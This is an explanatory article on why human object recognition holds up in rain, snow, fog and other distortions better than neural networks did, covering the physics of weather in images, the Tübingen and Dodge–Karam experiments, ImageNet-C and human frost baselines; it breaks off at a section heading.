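# Human recognition in rain, snow and occlusion, and why machine vision has found it hard to match

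## What rain, snow and fog do to an image, and how recognition is measured

Object recognition is the ability to tell by sight what kind of thing something is, such as a dog, a truck or a chair. People do it within a fraction of a second, and they can still do it when bad weather obscures the view. Computers have done it well only since the early 2010s, using neural networks, which are programs that learn to label photographs from large numbers of labelled examples. For years these networks did well on clear photographs but badly on degraded ones. Vision scientists study that gap to learn how human sight works, and engineers study it because a driverless car has to recognise objects in the rain.

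Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), a group based mainly at the University of Tübingen, wrote in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that human object recognition is "largely unimpaired" when there are raindrops or snowflakes in front of an object. This claim is often repeated. They granted that people see plenty of rain and snow in a lifetime, but doubted that this exposure explains everything. They argued that someone who has never been in a shower of confetti still recognises things effortlessly at a carnival parade. In their view, human vision has some general way of coping that also works for disturbances a person has never met.

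Both remarks are everyday observations in the paper's introduction, with no data behind them. The paper's twelve experiments used noise, blur, lowered contrast, rotation and other computer-made changes to photographs, but not rain or snow. People held up better than the networks on most of these changes, but the results are not evidence about weather, which affects an image in several quite different ways.

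### Rain

Garg and Nayar, in *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop*, sort weather by the size of its particles. The droplets in fog, mist and haze measure 1 to 10 micrometres, far too small for a camera to detect individually, so an image shows only their combined effect. Raindrops move and measure 1 to 10 millimetres, large enough for a camera to record individually.

A camera gathers light for a short time, the exposure, and anything that moves during that time smears, so falling raindrops appear as streaks. Large drops fall at up to about 9.4 metres per second. In a 30-millisecond exposure, which *GTAV-NightRain* (2022) treats as normal, a drop at that speed falls about 28 centimetres. People also see streaks, which *Realistic real time rain rendering* attributes to the persistence of images on the retina.

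A streak does not hide what lies behind it. Any one pixel has the drop in front of it for only part of the exposure, and for the rest of the time it collects light from the background:

recorded light = (τ/T) × light from the drop + (1 − τ/T) × light from the background

T is the exposure and τ the time the drop spends in front of that pixel. *Removing rain streaks by a linear model* (2018) puts the upper limit of τ at 1.2 milliseconds, so in a 30-millisecond exposure the pixel records the background at least 96% of the time. The streak is still visible because the drop can be much brighter than what is behind it. Garg and Nayar found that each drop acts as a wide-angle lens, bending light from almost half of the surroundings towards the viewer. A drop in front of a dark doorway therefore still directs light from the sky to the viewer.

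The same shower can look heavy in one photograph and faint in another. *When Does a Camera See Rain?* reports that the visibility of rain depends strongly on exposure time and depth of field, and that the right settings can reduce or even remove the rain in an image.

Most raindrops are too far from the camera to make a visible streak, and together they act as a thin fog. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, calculated that in heavy rain of 50 millimetres an hour, only 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more in the image from a typical car camera. They knew of no set of labelled photographs with a measured rainfall rate for each picture, so researchers who want a controlled amount of rain have to draw it onto clear photographs. Rain also wets the road, adds reflections and comes with a dull sky, and a simulation of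 streaks and distant drops alone leaves out these effects.

### Snow, and drops or ice on the glass

Light, powdery snowflakes fall at roughly half a metre per second, so they travel about 8 millimetres in 1/60 of a second, while a large raindrop travels 16 centimetres. Their streaks are therefore short. In *computer database for falling snowflakes*, a study that used that shutter speed, the streaks were somewhat longer than the flakes. A slow flake stays in front of the same pixels for more of the exposure, and it blocks and scatters light that a drop of water would let through. Snow therefore acts as an occluder, meaning something that hides part of the scene. A flake hides more when it is closer to the camera. At half a metre from the lens, a flake 5 millimetres across covers as much of the view as an object half a metre wide at 50 metres.

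According to *Rain and Snow Removal via Spatio-Temporal Frequency Analysis*, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, each drop or flake affects only a few pixels, but together they produce a flicker that irritates people and confuses vision programs. Because the flakes keep moving, whatever one covers at one moment is usually visible the next, so someone who keeps looking can see parts of the scene that a single photograph leaves hidden.

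Unlike falling rain, a drop on a lens or windscreen stays in place, so it spoils the same part of the view until it runs off or a wiper removes it. If the camera is focused on the road, the drop also appears as a soft blob that smears the scene behind it over many pixels. Ice and frost can do the same across the whole pane.

Lying snow changes the appearance of the object itself, rather than obscuring the view between it and the viewer. Ten centimetres of snow on a parked car hides its colour, its surface texture and part of its outline, and the background may be equally white. A viewer then has to recognise the car from its general shape and the setting.

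### Fog

Fog removes contrast. Part of the light from an object scatters out of the line of sight on its way to the viewer, and the fog scatters daylight from elsewhere into it. This added light, the airlight, makes a distant hillside look pale. The usual equation combines the two effects:

observed light = object light × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object, β increases with the thickness of the fog, and t is the fraction of the object's own light that gets through. Fog multiplies the difference in brightness between two points at the same distance by t, so t is also the fraction of contrast that remains.

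Calculating β from a weather report requires a definition of visibility, and one convention is the distance at which contrast has dropped to 2%. If visibility is 200 metres, then exp(−200β) = 0.02, so β = 3.912/200, or about 0.0196 per metre. An object 100 metres away then keeps exp(−1.96), or about 14%, of its contrast.

The 2% figure overstates how well the eye detects contrast in practice. *Meteorological Visibility*, a dictionary entry from IALA, the international body for lighthouses and other aids to navigation, gives 2% for ideal daylight conditions in a laboratory and 5% as the agreed value for practical observation. Weather instruments also use 5%. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes sensors that measure the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength. Work on artificial fog for driving images uses 5% as well, from *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding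 with Synthetic Data* (2017) to *FogDrive* (2026). At 5%, the same 200 metres of visibility means a thinner fog, with β about 0.015.

| Distance to the object | Contrast left, visibility 200 m at the 2% threshold | Contrast left, visibility 200 m at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 61% | 69% |
| 50 m | 38% | 47% |
| 100 m | 14% | 22% |
| 200 m | 2% | 5% |

The table also shows that fog hardly affects the view of a car at 25 metres but almost completely hides one at 200 metres. The equation assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that the airlight is the same across the scene. The second assumption generally holds only by day, because at night headlamps and street lamps light the fog in patches.

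One of the twelve Tübingen experiments comes close to simulating fog, though the paper does not describe it that way. To lower contrast to a level c, Geirhos and colleagues multiplied every pixel by c and added (1 − c)/2. This is the fog equation with t equal to c and a mid-grey airlight. Their test images were in effect photographs of foggy scenes in which everything is the same distance from the camera, and their 15% contrast level is close to the worked example of an object 100 metres away.

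### How a network learns, and what its test score covers

A photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. The last layer gives a score for every possible label. At first the weights are random, and so are the answers. To train the network, a program shows it a labelled photograph, measures how far its scores are from the right answer, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts all the weights a little to reduce the error. The program repeats this many millions of times. The photographs usually come from ImageNet, whose standard training set holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

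This procedure rewards any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the label in the training photographs, including patterns that a little noise or a few snowflakes would destroy. It does not require any understanding of dogs or trucks.

Researchers then test the network on photographs they kept out of training. If these come from the same source as the training photographs, the score is a fair estimate of how the network will do on more photographs from that source, but not on photographs from elsewhere. The range of images a network learned from is its training distribution, and images of a kind not represented there are out-of-distribution, or OOD. A network can score 95% on clear photographs and still fail in a snowstorm. The line between training and OOD images is seldom sharp, though, because a large enough collection of photographs will contain some snow.

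The same distinction applies to people, but the confetti example illustrates it rather weakly. Confetti is supposed to be out-of-distribution for someone who has never been to a carnival, yet most such people have seen falling snow or leaves, which look a good deal like it. Geirhos and colleagues had a better argument, because people have never seen many of the exact distortions in their experiments.

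### The standard comparison of people and networks

People and networks can be compared only if they do the same task. ImageNet's own labels are too specific for this, because they include over a hundred breeds that most people would simply call "dog". Geirhos and colleagues therefore used 16 everyday categories, including airplane, bear, bottle, chair, knife and truck. They added up a network's scores for all the ImageNet classes in each category and took the category with the highest total as the network's answer. Random guessing is right 1 time in 16, or 6.25%.

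Each trial for a human observer lasted 2.2 seconds:

- a small square in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds, to fix the gaze
- the image, for 200 milliseconds
- a pattern of noise, for another 200 milliseconds
- the 16 category icons, for 1.5 seconds, in which the observer clicked on one

The noise pattern that replaces the image is a backward mask. The networks in the comparison passed each image through their layers once. The brain also has recurrent processing, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones, and this takes time. The experimenters meant the mask to cut this processing short, as far as possible, so that they could compare one quick pass in the brain with one in the networks. The task therefore measures recognition at a first glance. It may understate what people can do with a few seconds and a moving scene, as they have when they watch snow fall.

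The experimenters repeat this with many images at several strengths of a corruption, which is a change such as noise or blur that doesn't alter what the object is. They then plot the share of correct answers against the strength of the corruption. The less the curve falls, the more robust the recognition. A network may be more accurate than people on clean images and still be less robust, if its accuracy falls faster. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, has 15 corruptions, including snow, frost and fog, each at five strengths.

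### Error consistency

Two observers can have identical curves and fail on different images. If a network misses the dogs that people find easy and gets the ones they find hard, it is probably not recognising dogs the way people do. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure for this, error consistency, which they took over from a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

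κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share of images on which they would agree if their errors were independent. For observers with accuracies p and q, it equals pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If two observers each get 80 of 100 images right, chance alone would make both right on 64 and both wrong on 4, an expected agreement of 68%. If they actually agree on 84, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They share 12 of the 20 errors each made, where chance would give 4. A κ of 0 means that the errors coincide no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that they coincide completely. In the 2020 comparison, networks trained on ImageNet agreed closely with one another, but their κ with people was near zero on line drawings.

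κ is a useful measure, but a high value does not prove that two observers work in the same way, since different methods can fail on the same hard images. It also varies widely between pairs of human observers, from 0.150 to 0.812 in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026). *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) adds margins of error to an earlier ranking of models, and these are too wide to separate any model clearly from its neighbours. The broader finding that people agree more with each other than with the models still holds.

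*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) raises another problem with the earlier comparisons, that of observers with very unequal accuracy. If a person gets 95% of the images right and a network gets 55%, κ cannot rise above 0.12. Even if the network fails on every image that the person fails on, they agree on only 60% of images, compared with the 54.5% expected by chance. A low κ between a person and a much weaker network may therefore reflect the network's poor accuracy as much as any difference in how the two process images.

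## The Tübingen experiment: people and networks on twelve kinds of distorted photograph

The 2018 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues is the founding study of this subject, but the networks it tested, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, date from the mid-2010s. Models trained on far larger collections of photographs have since closed most of the gap in accuracy between networks and people. The human measurements are still useful, and so is the question the study raised of whether a network that has learned to cope with some distortions can cope with a new one.

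### The observers and the photographs

Geirhos and colleagues ran twelve experiments on separate days and collected 82,880 trials. Most experiments had five or six students, but the comparison of colour with greyscale had three. One observer had also co-written the paper. The observers sat in a dark room with their chins on a rest, 1.23 metres from a screen. Each photograph was about 6.5 centimetres wide and appeared for 200 milliseconds. Nobody saw the same photograph twice in an experiment.

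Seven of the twelve distortions came in eight strengths. At each strength an observer saw 160 photographs, ten from each of the 16 categories, so five observers gave 800 answers. That is enough to measure their average accuracy to within about four percentage points, and many of the gaps between people and networks were much larger. But with so few observers, we can learn little about how much people in general differ. All the observers were between 19 and 28 and had normal or corrected vision.

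The test photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so all three networks had already trained on undistorted versions of them. This gave the networks an advantage on the clean photographs and makes their failures on the distorted ones more striking.

### Results by distortion

People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed, either to greyscale or to the opposite colours at the same brightness.

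People had a small lead on three distortions: low contrast, phase noise and power equalisation. The last two work on the striped patterns that add up to make any image, which differ in width, strength and position. Phase noise shifts each pattern by a random amount, and power equalisation leaves the patterns in place but gives each one its average strength across all the test images.

The lead was larger on the remaining seven experiments:

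- uniform noise, which adds a random amount of brightness or darkness to every pixel
- low-pass filtering, which blurs the image
- high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail, so that the picture looks like faint outlines on grey
- rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees
- three versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which displaces the details of an image so that it looks somewhat like an object seen out of the corner of the eye

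*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) had already reported some of these experiments, with AlexNet and VGG-16 alongside GoogLeNet. It gave exact figures for uniform noise. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a noise width of 0.1 means each pixel changes by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Observer | Correct without noise | Correct at noise width 0.1 | Noise width at which about 46% are correct | Most frequent answer at noise width 0.35 |
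|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 | none stands out |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 | dog (62.5% of answers) |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 | bottle (85.7%) |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 | bottle (92.3%) |

Without noise, VGG-16 was more accurate than people. A little noise lowered people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and each network's by more than 45. The noise had to be between 3.5 and 6 times as wide for people's accuracy to fall to the same level as the networks'.

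On the most coherent version of the eidolon images, people and networks differed most at a medium distortion strength, where people got 75.3% right and the networks averaged 38.3%.

Low contrast is the distortion that resembles fog, and VGG-16 was about as robust to it as people were. People therefore had one of their smallest advantages in the experiment closest to a real weather condition. The stronger distortions impaired people considerably. They got fewer than half the photographs right at 5% contrast and were guessing at 1%, where VGG-16 still got 17.5% right.

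### How the networks' answers collapsed onto a few classes

When people can barely make out a picture, their guesses spread over many categories. The networks instead gave nearly the same answer for every picture. Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-152 answered almost nothing but "bottle" under strong uniform noise, and mostly "dog" or "bird" under phase noise.

They measured this with the entropy of the answers:

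H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that fall in category i. If an observer uses all 16 categories equally often, H is 4 bits, and if every answer is the same, H is 0. For the human observers, H stayed near 4 bits on most of the distorted images. In the 2017 experiments, H for AlexNet and GoogLeNet came close to 0 once the noise width reached 0.6.

Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that the networks' most frequent answers did not match the shares of the categories in ImageNet, and that these answers varied between networks and between distortions. The networks were therefore not answering in proportion to how common each category is, which is the sensible strategy when there is nothing to see.

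A peer reviewer of the paper by Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the collapse came partly from counting only the highest-scoring category as the answer. If several categories scored nearly the same, with "bottle" always slightly ahead, it would be fairer to flatten the scores and draw an answer at random in proportion to them. Geirhos and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152. At a noise width of 0.1, flattening the scores until the answers were as varied as people's brought the network's accuracy below 10%, compared with 75% for people. Evidently, the usual method was missing little information about the right answer in the network's scores.

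The networks' confidence scores were also a poor guide to how distorted an image was. For uniform noise and the eidolon distortions, all three networks' scores rose again at some of the higher strengths. A program that used low scores as a warning would miss some of the most distorted images.

People and networks made different errors even when they were equally accurate. In the 2017 study, Geirhos and colleagues compared them at the noise widths that gave each about 46% correct. Their mistakes were similar on nearly clean images but very different on noisy ones, mainly because the networks increasingly chose a few categories.

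### Dodge and Karam's earlier comparisons

Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam of Arizona State University had started on the same problem a little earlier. For their 2016 conference paper, *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, they tested four networks on blur, noise, low contrast and two kinds of image compression. Blur and noise harmed the networks' performance most. Dodge and Karam then compared networks with people in two experiments.

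In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) recruited 15 people online to identify ten breeds of dog. They dropped one participant, who had scored only 8% on clean photographs. The others had unlimited time and could check sample pictures of each breed while they decided. Dodge and Karam also fine-tuned networks that already recognised clear photographs by training them further on noisy or blurred ones. This helped, but the fine-tuned networks were still much less accurate than people.

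The second experiment, unlike the first, limited viewing time. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, showed eight people in a laboratory photographs of easily distinguished animals for 100 milliseconds each, too short for an eye movement. A small cross, not a mask, followed each photograph, so the observers may have had longer to process it than a mask would have allowed. This time the fine-tuned networks came close to people at most distortion strengths and fell behind only at the heaviest.

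Both experiments used a scoring method that probably raised people's scores somewhat. Each photograph appeared first at its most distorted, and anyone who identified it got credit for all the milder versions as well. Those who got it wrong saw a milder version later. With ten breeds, someone who guessed at random each time would have credit for 27% of the photographs by the third distortion level, compared with 10% from a single guess. Dodge and Karam tested the networks the same way, but a network that answers with the same breed every time gains nothing from extra attempts. The bias cannot explain the human lead at the heaviest distortion, where everyone had only one attempt.

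Dodge and Karam also argued that the 2017 Tübingen study gave people an unfair advantage, because its networks had never trained on distorted images, while its human observers might well have seen some before.

### Training networks on the distortions

To answer this objection, in the second half of the 2018 paper, Geirhos and colleagues trained a series of ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted photographs of the 16 categories. They trained each of the first nine on only one type of image, at every strength used in the test. For comparison, they used only ordinary colour photographs for one of the nine. They also added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white and which they had not shown to people.

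The table gives the results of Geirhos and colleagues at one medium strength of each distortion. The third column shows results for the network trained on ordinary colour photographs, and the fourth shows results for the specialist, which was trained on the distortion in that row. The last column shows results for a single network trained on everything in the table except uniform noise.

| Test images | People | Trained on ordinary photographs | Specialist | Trained on all but uniform noise |
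|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, undistorted | 89% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Greyscale | 87% | 88% | 96% | 95% |
| Contrast of 5% | 48% | 13% | 89% | 91% |
| Blur | 50% | 21% | 93% | 91% |
| High-pass filter | 49% | 19% | 78% | 75% |
| Phase noise | 57% | 23% | 81% | 83% |
| Rotation by 90° | 79% | 37% | 89% | 80% |
| Uniform noise | 46% | 6% | 80% | 11% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | not measured | 6% | 79% | 79% |

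Every network trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion, usually by a wide margin. At five per cent contrast an image is almost uniformly grey, yet a network trained on such images got 89% right, compared with 48% for people. The images evidently contained enough information for recognition, and an ordinary network of the time could learn to use it.

Dodge and Karam's fine-tuned networks never outperformed people, probably because they were trained on far fewer photographs. They had 250 training photographs for the ten breeds and 200 in the second study, while the Tübingen group used about a fifth of ImageNet, or roughly 260,000.

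The specialist networks did badly on distortions they had not been trained on. The salt-and-pepper specialist got 10% right on uniform noise, and the uniform-noise specialist got 6% on salt-and-pepper noise, no better than guessing. *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (2017), another paper by Dodge and Karam, had already found that networks fine-tuned on noise failed on blur, and vice versa. But noise and blur are very different, whereas the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

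A plausible explanation is that the two noises call for opposite methods, though Geirhos and colleagues did not test this. At the strength in the table, salt-and-pepper noise leaves 80% of the pixels unchanged, so a network can learn to ignore the extreme ones and use the rest. Uniform noise changes every pixel by a moderate amount, so a network has to average over neighbouring pixels, and a few pure black or white ones would distort the average.

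A specialist's failure on a new distortion is weaker evidence than it seems, because these networks were trained on such a narrow range of images. The uniform-noise specialist got 8% of ordinary colour photographs right. All its training images were grey and at 30% of normal contrast, so a clear colour photograph was as unlike its training images as a new distortion was.

Other networks trained on equal parts uniform noise and a second distortion. They did better than the specialists, but they also trained for twice as long. A network that trained that long on uniform noise alone improved from 80% to 90%, so the extra training may account for most of the gain.

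The last column shows the most demanding test, of a network trained on eight of the nine image types. It did better than people on all of those eight for which there are human data, but got only 11% right on uniform noise, the type left out. A second network, trained on everything except salt-and-pepper noise, got 14% right on that. Guessing gives 6.25%, and networks that had trained on the missing noise scored above 70%. A change of contrast or colour can't explain the low scores, because both kinds of noise were added to the same grey, low-contrast photographs and only the pattern of the noise was new.

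### The argument from unlimited distortions

Geirhos and colleagues concluded from these results that a network copes with the distortions it was trained on but not with others. Nobody can train a network on every possible distortion, because the number is unlimited. People cope with distortions they have never met, so such robustness is possible. In the researchers' view, networks must therefore lack something that training on more distortions would not supply.

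Even if the number of possible distortions is unlimited, training on a finite sample might prepare a network for new ones. The number of possible photographs of dogs is also unlimited, and a network still learns to recognise new ones from a finite sample. The same could work for distortions if training on some carries over to others, but there was little evidence on that. In the demanding test, Geirhos and colleagues left only two distortions out of training, and both were noise, which they described as one of the hardest for every network.

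The Tübingen results also show some transfer between distortions. The blur specialist got 47% right on phase noise and 40% on low contrast, compared with 23% and 13% for the network trained on ordinary photographs. Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues reported in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) that carefully tuned training on two other kinds of noise carried over surprisingly well to corruptions the network had not seen. The Tübingen paper's own claims are cautiously worded in places. Its discussion suggests only that training on distortions "may be insufficient", and its conclusion is that such training cannot remove the differences "in our setting".

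The claim about people is also open to doubt. In the 2017 study, Geirhos and colleagues addressed the objection that people have an advantage because they have seen fog and snow before. They replied that hardly anyone can have had much experience of eidolon distortions, yet people still recognised the distorted objects far better than the networks did. This is a good answer, but the eidolon method was designed to imitate what people see away from the centre of their gaze, and people have a lifetime of practice at that. Blur is familiar to anyone who has taken off their glasses. Among the distortions on which people had a clear lead, high-pass filtering is perhaps the rarest in everyday life.

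The study did not test people on salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that informal comparisons "strongly suggest" people would do about as well on it as on uniform noise. They are probably right, since the two sets of pictures look similar. Even so, the paper's best-known result contrasts a measured failure by networks with a human ability that the study did not measure. The study also did not have people practise on one unfamiliar distortion and then test them on another, as the training experiments did with networks.

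Another reviewer of the paper by Geirhos and colleagues thought the main result unsurprising, because networks can be expected to do badly on data unlike their training data. That is fair, but few people would have predicted how badly. A network that had mastered eight kinds of image scored only 11% on a ninth that looks much like one of the eight.

### Explanations for the human advantage

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks might do worse than people on distorted photographs because of the networks' structure, training images or training method. They also pointed to some mechanisms in human vision that the networks lacked. Networks trained on a particular distortion handled it well, which counts against structure as a complete explanation, at least for distortions known in advance.

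One of these is local gain control, in which a neuron adjusts its response to the activity of the neurons around it. In a simplified form:

response = input to the neuron / (constant + average input to its neighbours)

Suppose a neuron has an input of 8, its neighbours average 4 and the constant is 0.1. The response is 8/(4 + 0.1), or 1.95. If fog cuts all the inputs to a quarter, the response becomes 2/(1 + 0.1), or 1.82. The contrast has fallen by 75% but the response by only 7%, so the later stages of the visual system receive almost the same signal as before. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that engineers could build such a mechanism into a network, adjust an image's contrast before the network receives it, or simply train on images of varying contrast.

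Gain control is a convincing explanation of how people cope with low contrast, but the three ImageNet-trained networks were only slightly worse than people at low contrast. They were much worse with noise, and it is less clear how gain control would help there. Noise raises the activity of a neuron and its neighbours together, and dividing one by the other does not separate the object from the noise. The 2018 paper does not test gain control. It also cites evidence that networks cope better with many distortions if they rely more on an object's shape and less on its surface texture.

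In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues also suggested that a network may treat noise as part of the object's surface, while a person sees it as a separate layer in front of the picture. This idea bears more directly on snow. Research on human vision suggests that the brain sorts surfaces by depth at an intermediate stage, before it identifies objects. A viewer who sees the specks as a nearer layer can ignore them, even if they are an unfamiliar kind. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this idea either, and they left open whether networks could learn such layering from more varied noise or would need a different structure.

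## Frost and snow added to photographs: people and networks compared

The Tübingen experiments included no weather. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) made snow, frost and fog part of the standard test for image-recognition networks. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions at five severities to the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which networks do not train on, to produce 3.75 million test images. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and a change in brightness), and digital effects such as heavy compression. Rain is not among the 15. The closest effect is "spatter", which imitates rain or mud on a lens and is one of four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for researchers to use while developing a network.

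Hendrycks and Dietterich write in their introduction that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people, even in new combinations. They give the example of a new Instagram filter, which people cope with easily. However, they tested no people, so ImageNet-C could rank networks only against one another, not against human vision.

### How ImageNet-C simulates snow, frost and fog

The software library yamle contains an adapted copy of the benchmark's code, which shows how each effect works. To add snow, the program goes through five steps:

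1. It gives every pixel a random brightness and enlarges the resulting pattern, so that single bright pixels grow into flakes.
2. It turns everything below a threshold black, which leaves bright specks on a black background.
3. It smears all the specks in one direction, at a random slant.
4. It bleaches the photograph by mixing it with a brighter, greyer version of itself.
5. It adds the specks to the photograph, together with a copy of them turned upside down.

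*Cold Diffusion* (2022), which borrowed the procedure to train networks to restore snowy pictures, notes that one setting controls how "windy" the snow looks.

The bleaching causes much of the damage. At the highest severity, a grey pixel of brightness g, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, becomes 0.55g + 0.45(1.5g + 0.5), or 1.225g + 0.225. Any grey brighter than about 0.63 turns pure white before the program adds any flakes, so a white dog on a pale carpet would lose most of its outline. The simulated flakes hide less than real ones, which block the light from whatever is behind them. A simulated flake only adds light, so the photograph can still show through if the flake is faint.

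Frost is simpler to simulate. The program picks one of five stored pictures of frost, cuts out a random piece and adds it to the photograph, much like a double exposure. At the lowest severity, it adds 40% of the frost picture's brightness to the full brightness of the photograph. At the highest, it adds 75% of the frost picture's brightness to 60% of the photograph's. The simulation leaves out how ice on a real windscreen bends and scatters light, which smears the view.

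For fog, the program generates a random cloudy pattern, different for each image, and mixes it with the photograph. If the brightest pixel in the photograph is 1, the result is

foggy image = (photograph + c × cloud pattern) / (1 + c)

where c rises from 1.5 at the lowest severity to 3 at the highest. This is the usual fog equation with t = 1/(1 + c) and a patchy airlight, except that t does not depend on distance. The photograph keeps 40% of its contrast in the lightest fog and 25% in the heaviest. With a visibility of 200 metres at the 2% threshold, 25% is the contrast left in an object about 70 metres away. In real fog the foreground would be clearer than the background, but here the fog is just as thick in front of a nearby dog as in front of the hills behind it. It is also patchier at the higher severities, so a network has to cope with false light and dark areas as well as with low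 contrast.

### The scoring system and the early results

Hendrycks and Dietterich measure a network's error rate, the share of images it labels wrongly, at each of the five severities. They add up the five rates and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = 100 × (sum of the network's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

A score of 100 means the network made as many errors as AlexNet, and lower scores are better. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it hides how many images a network gets right. *VITA* (2022), a paper on data augmentation, lists AlexNet's error rates, and multiplying each corruption's score by the matching rate turns it back into a plain error percentage.

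The last row of the table, from *The Many Faces* (Hendrycks, 2021), describes a ResNet-50 first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet. Models trained on web-scale collections have since far surpassed all these scores.

| Network | Errors on clean photographs | Snow: score (errors) | Frost: score (errors) | Fog: score (errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 (87%) | 100 (83%) | 100 (82%) |
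| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 89 (77%) | 86 (71%) | 75 (61%) |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 78 (68%) | 75 (62%) | 66 (54%) |
| ResNet-50 with wider training | 22.4% | 69 (60%) | 71 (59%) | 61 (50%) |

The ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 76% of clean photographs correctly, but only about 32% in simulated snow, 38% behind frost and 46% in fog.

ResNet-50 was more accurate than AlexNet on snowy photographs almost entirely because it was better at clean ones. Snow raised AlexNet's error rate by 43 percentage points and ResNet-50's by 44, so the newer network was no more robust to snow. It was more robust to fog, which raised its error rate by 30 points compared with AlexNet's 38. Across all 15 corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness in this sense had "barely changed" between the two networks. They also called the supposedly superhuman networks of the day "decidedly subhuman", but they based that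 comparison with people on everyday experience rather than measurements.

Without human scores, nobody can tell how many of these errors a person would also have made. The ResNet-50's 68% on snow may reflect a weakness of the network, or the object may no longer be visible in many of the pictures. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering how models represent images, leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the damage often obscures the object and makes classification "impractical". That judgement, made by eye, may well be right, and a test on people could check it. The test would need broader labels than ImageNet's, such as the 16 categories from Tübingen.

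### Measuring people on frost

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) supplied part of the missing baseline in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the answers of the 7,718 who passed a qualification test and checks against careless answering. As in the Tübingen task, participants saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise mask, and chose one of 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on the originals.

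That is roughly 16 answers per person, whereas the Tübingen group had collected thousands from each of a few students. The online study therefore gives a better estimate of how the average person performs. It is less suited to measuring what a person can do under good conditions, because participants used their own screens at whatever distance and brightness they liked, which probably lowered their scores somewhat.

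Shen and colleagues used 14 corruptions, nine of them from ImageNet-C. Most are kinds of noise and blur, and the others change colour or brightness. Frost is the only weather effect apart from the brightness change, which ImageNet-C classes as weather, and the set does not include snow or fog. Shen and colleagues tested roughly 20 networks, from AlexNet to DINOv2, a large model that learned from unlabelled photographs and led the ImageNet-C rankings at the time.

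### A severity scale based on lost information

ImageNet-C's five severities are settings in a program, and the same setting can affect photographs very differently. For example, brightening may make the object in a dark picture easier to see but ruin a picture that is already bright. Shen and colleagues therefore measured severity by how much each picture was degraded, using visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula from research on image quality. VIF uses a statistical model of natural images and a model of the noise in human vision to estimate how much information a viewer could extract from the damaged picture, as a share of what they could extract from the original.

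severity = 1 − VIF

Severity ranges from 0 for an undamaged picture to 1 for a picture that has lost all its visual information. A change that improves the picture also counts as 0. In one of the paper's examples, a barely visible trace of frost scores 0.005, and two heavier coatings score 0.71 and 0.96.

On this scale ImageNet-C has large gaps. Its frost images cover only about 44% of the range, so a network could have a weakness at the remaining severities that the benchmark would miss. Shen and colleagues generated 50,000 new images for each corruption at randomly chosen strengths, and their frost images covered the whole range. They then sorted the images by severity, calculated the share of correct answers at each level, and fitted a smooth curve that could only fall as severity rose. Their measure of robustness is the area under this curve:

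robustness = ∫₀¹ s(v) dv

Here s(v) is the accuracy at severity v. Since the severity scale runs from 0 to 1, the area is the average accuracy when every severity is equally common. In real winters, light frost may be much more common than heavy frost, or the reverse. Shen and colleagues note that one could weight the severities differently for a particular use, such as heavy snow in the Arctic.

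They compare a network with people by laying the two curves over each other. The human-relative model robustness index, or HMRI, is the share of the area under the human curve that also lies under the network's curve:

HMRI = 1 − (area where people are ahead) / (total area under the human curve)

An HMRI of 1 means that the network is at least as accurate as people at every severity. The superiority index is the share of the area under the network's curve that lies above the human curve, and it is 0 for a network that is never more accurate than people. Two indices are needed because a network can do worse than people on lightly damaged pictures but better on heavily damaged ones, which a single average would hide.

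### The frost result worked through

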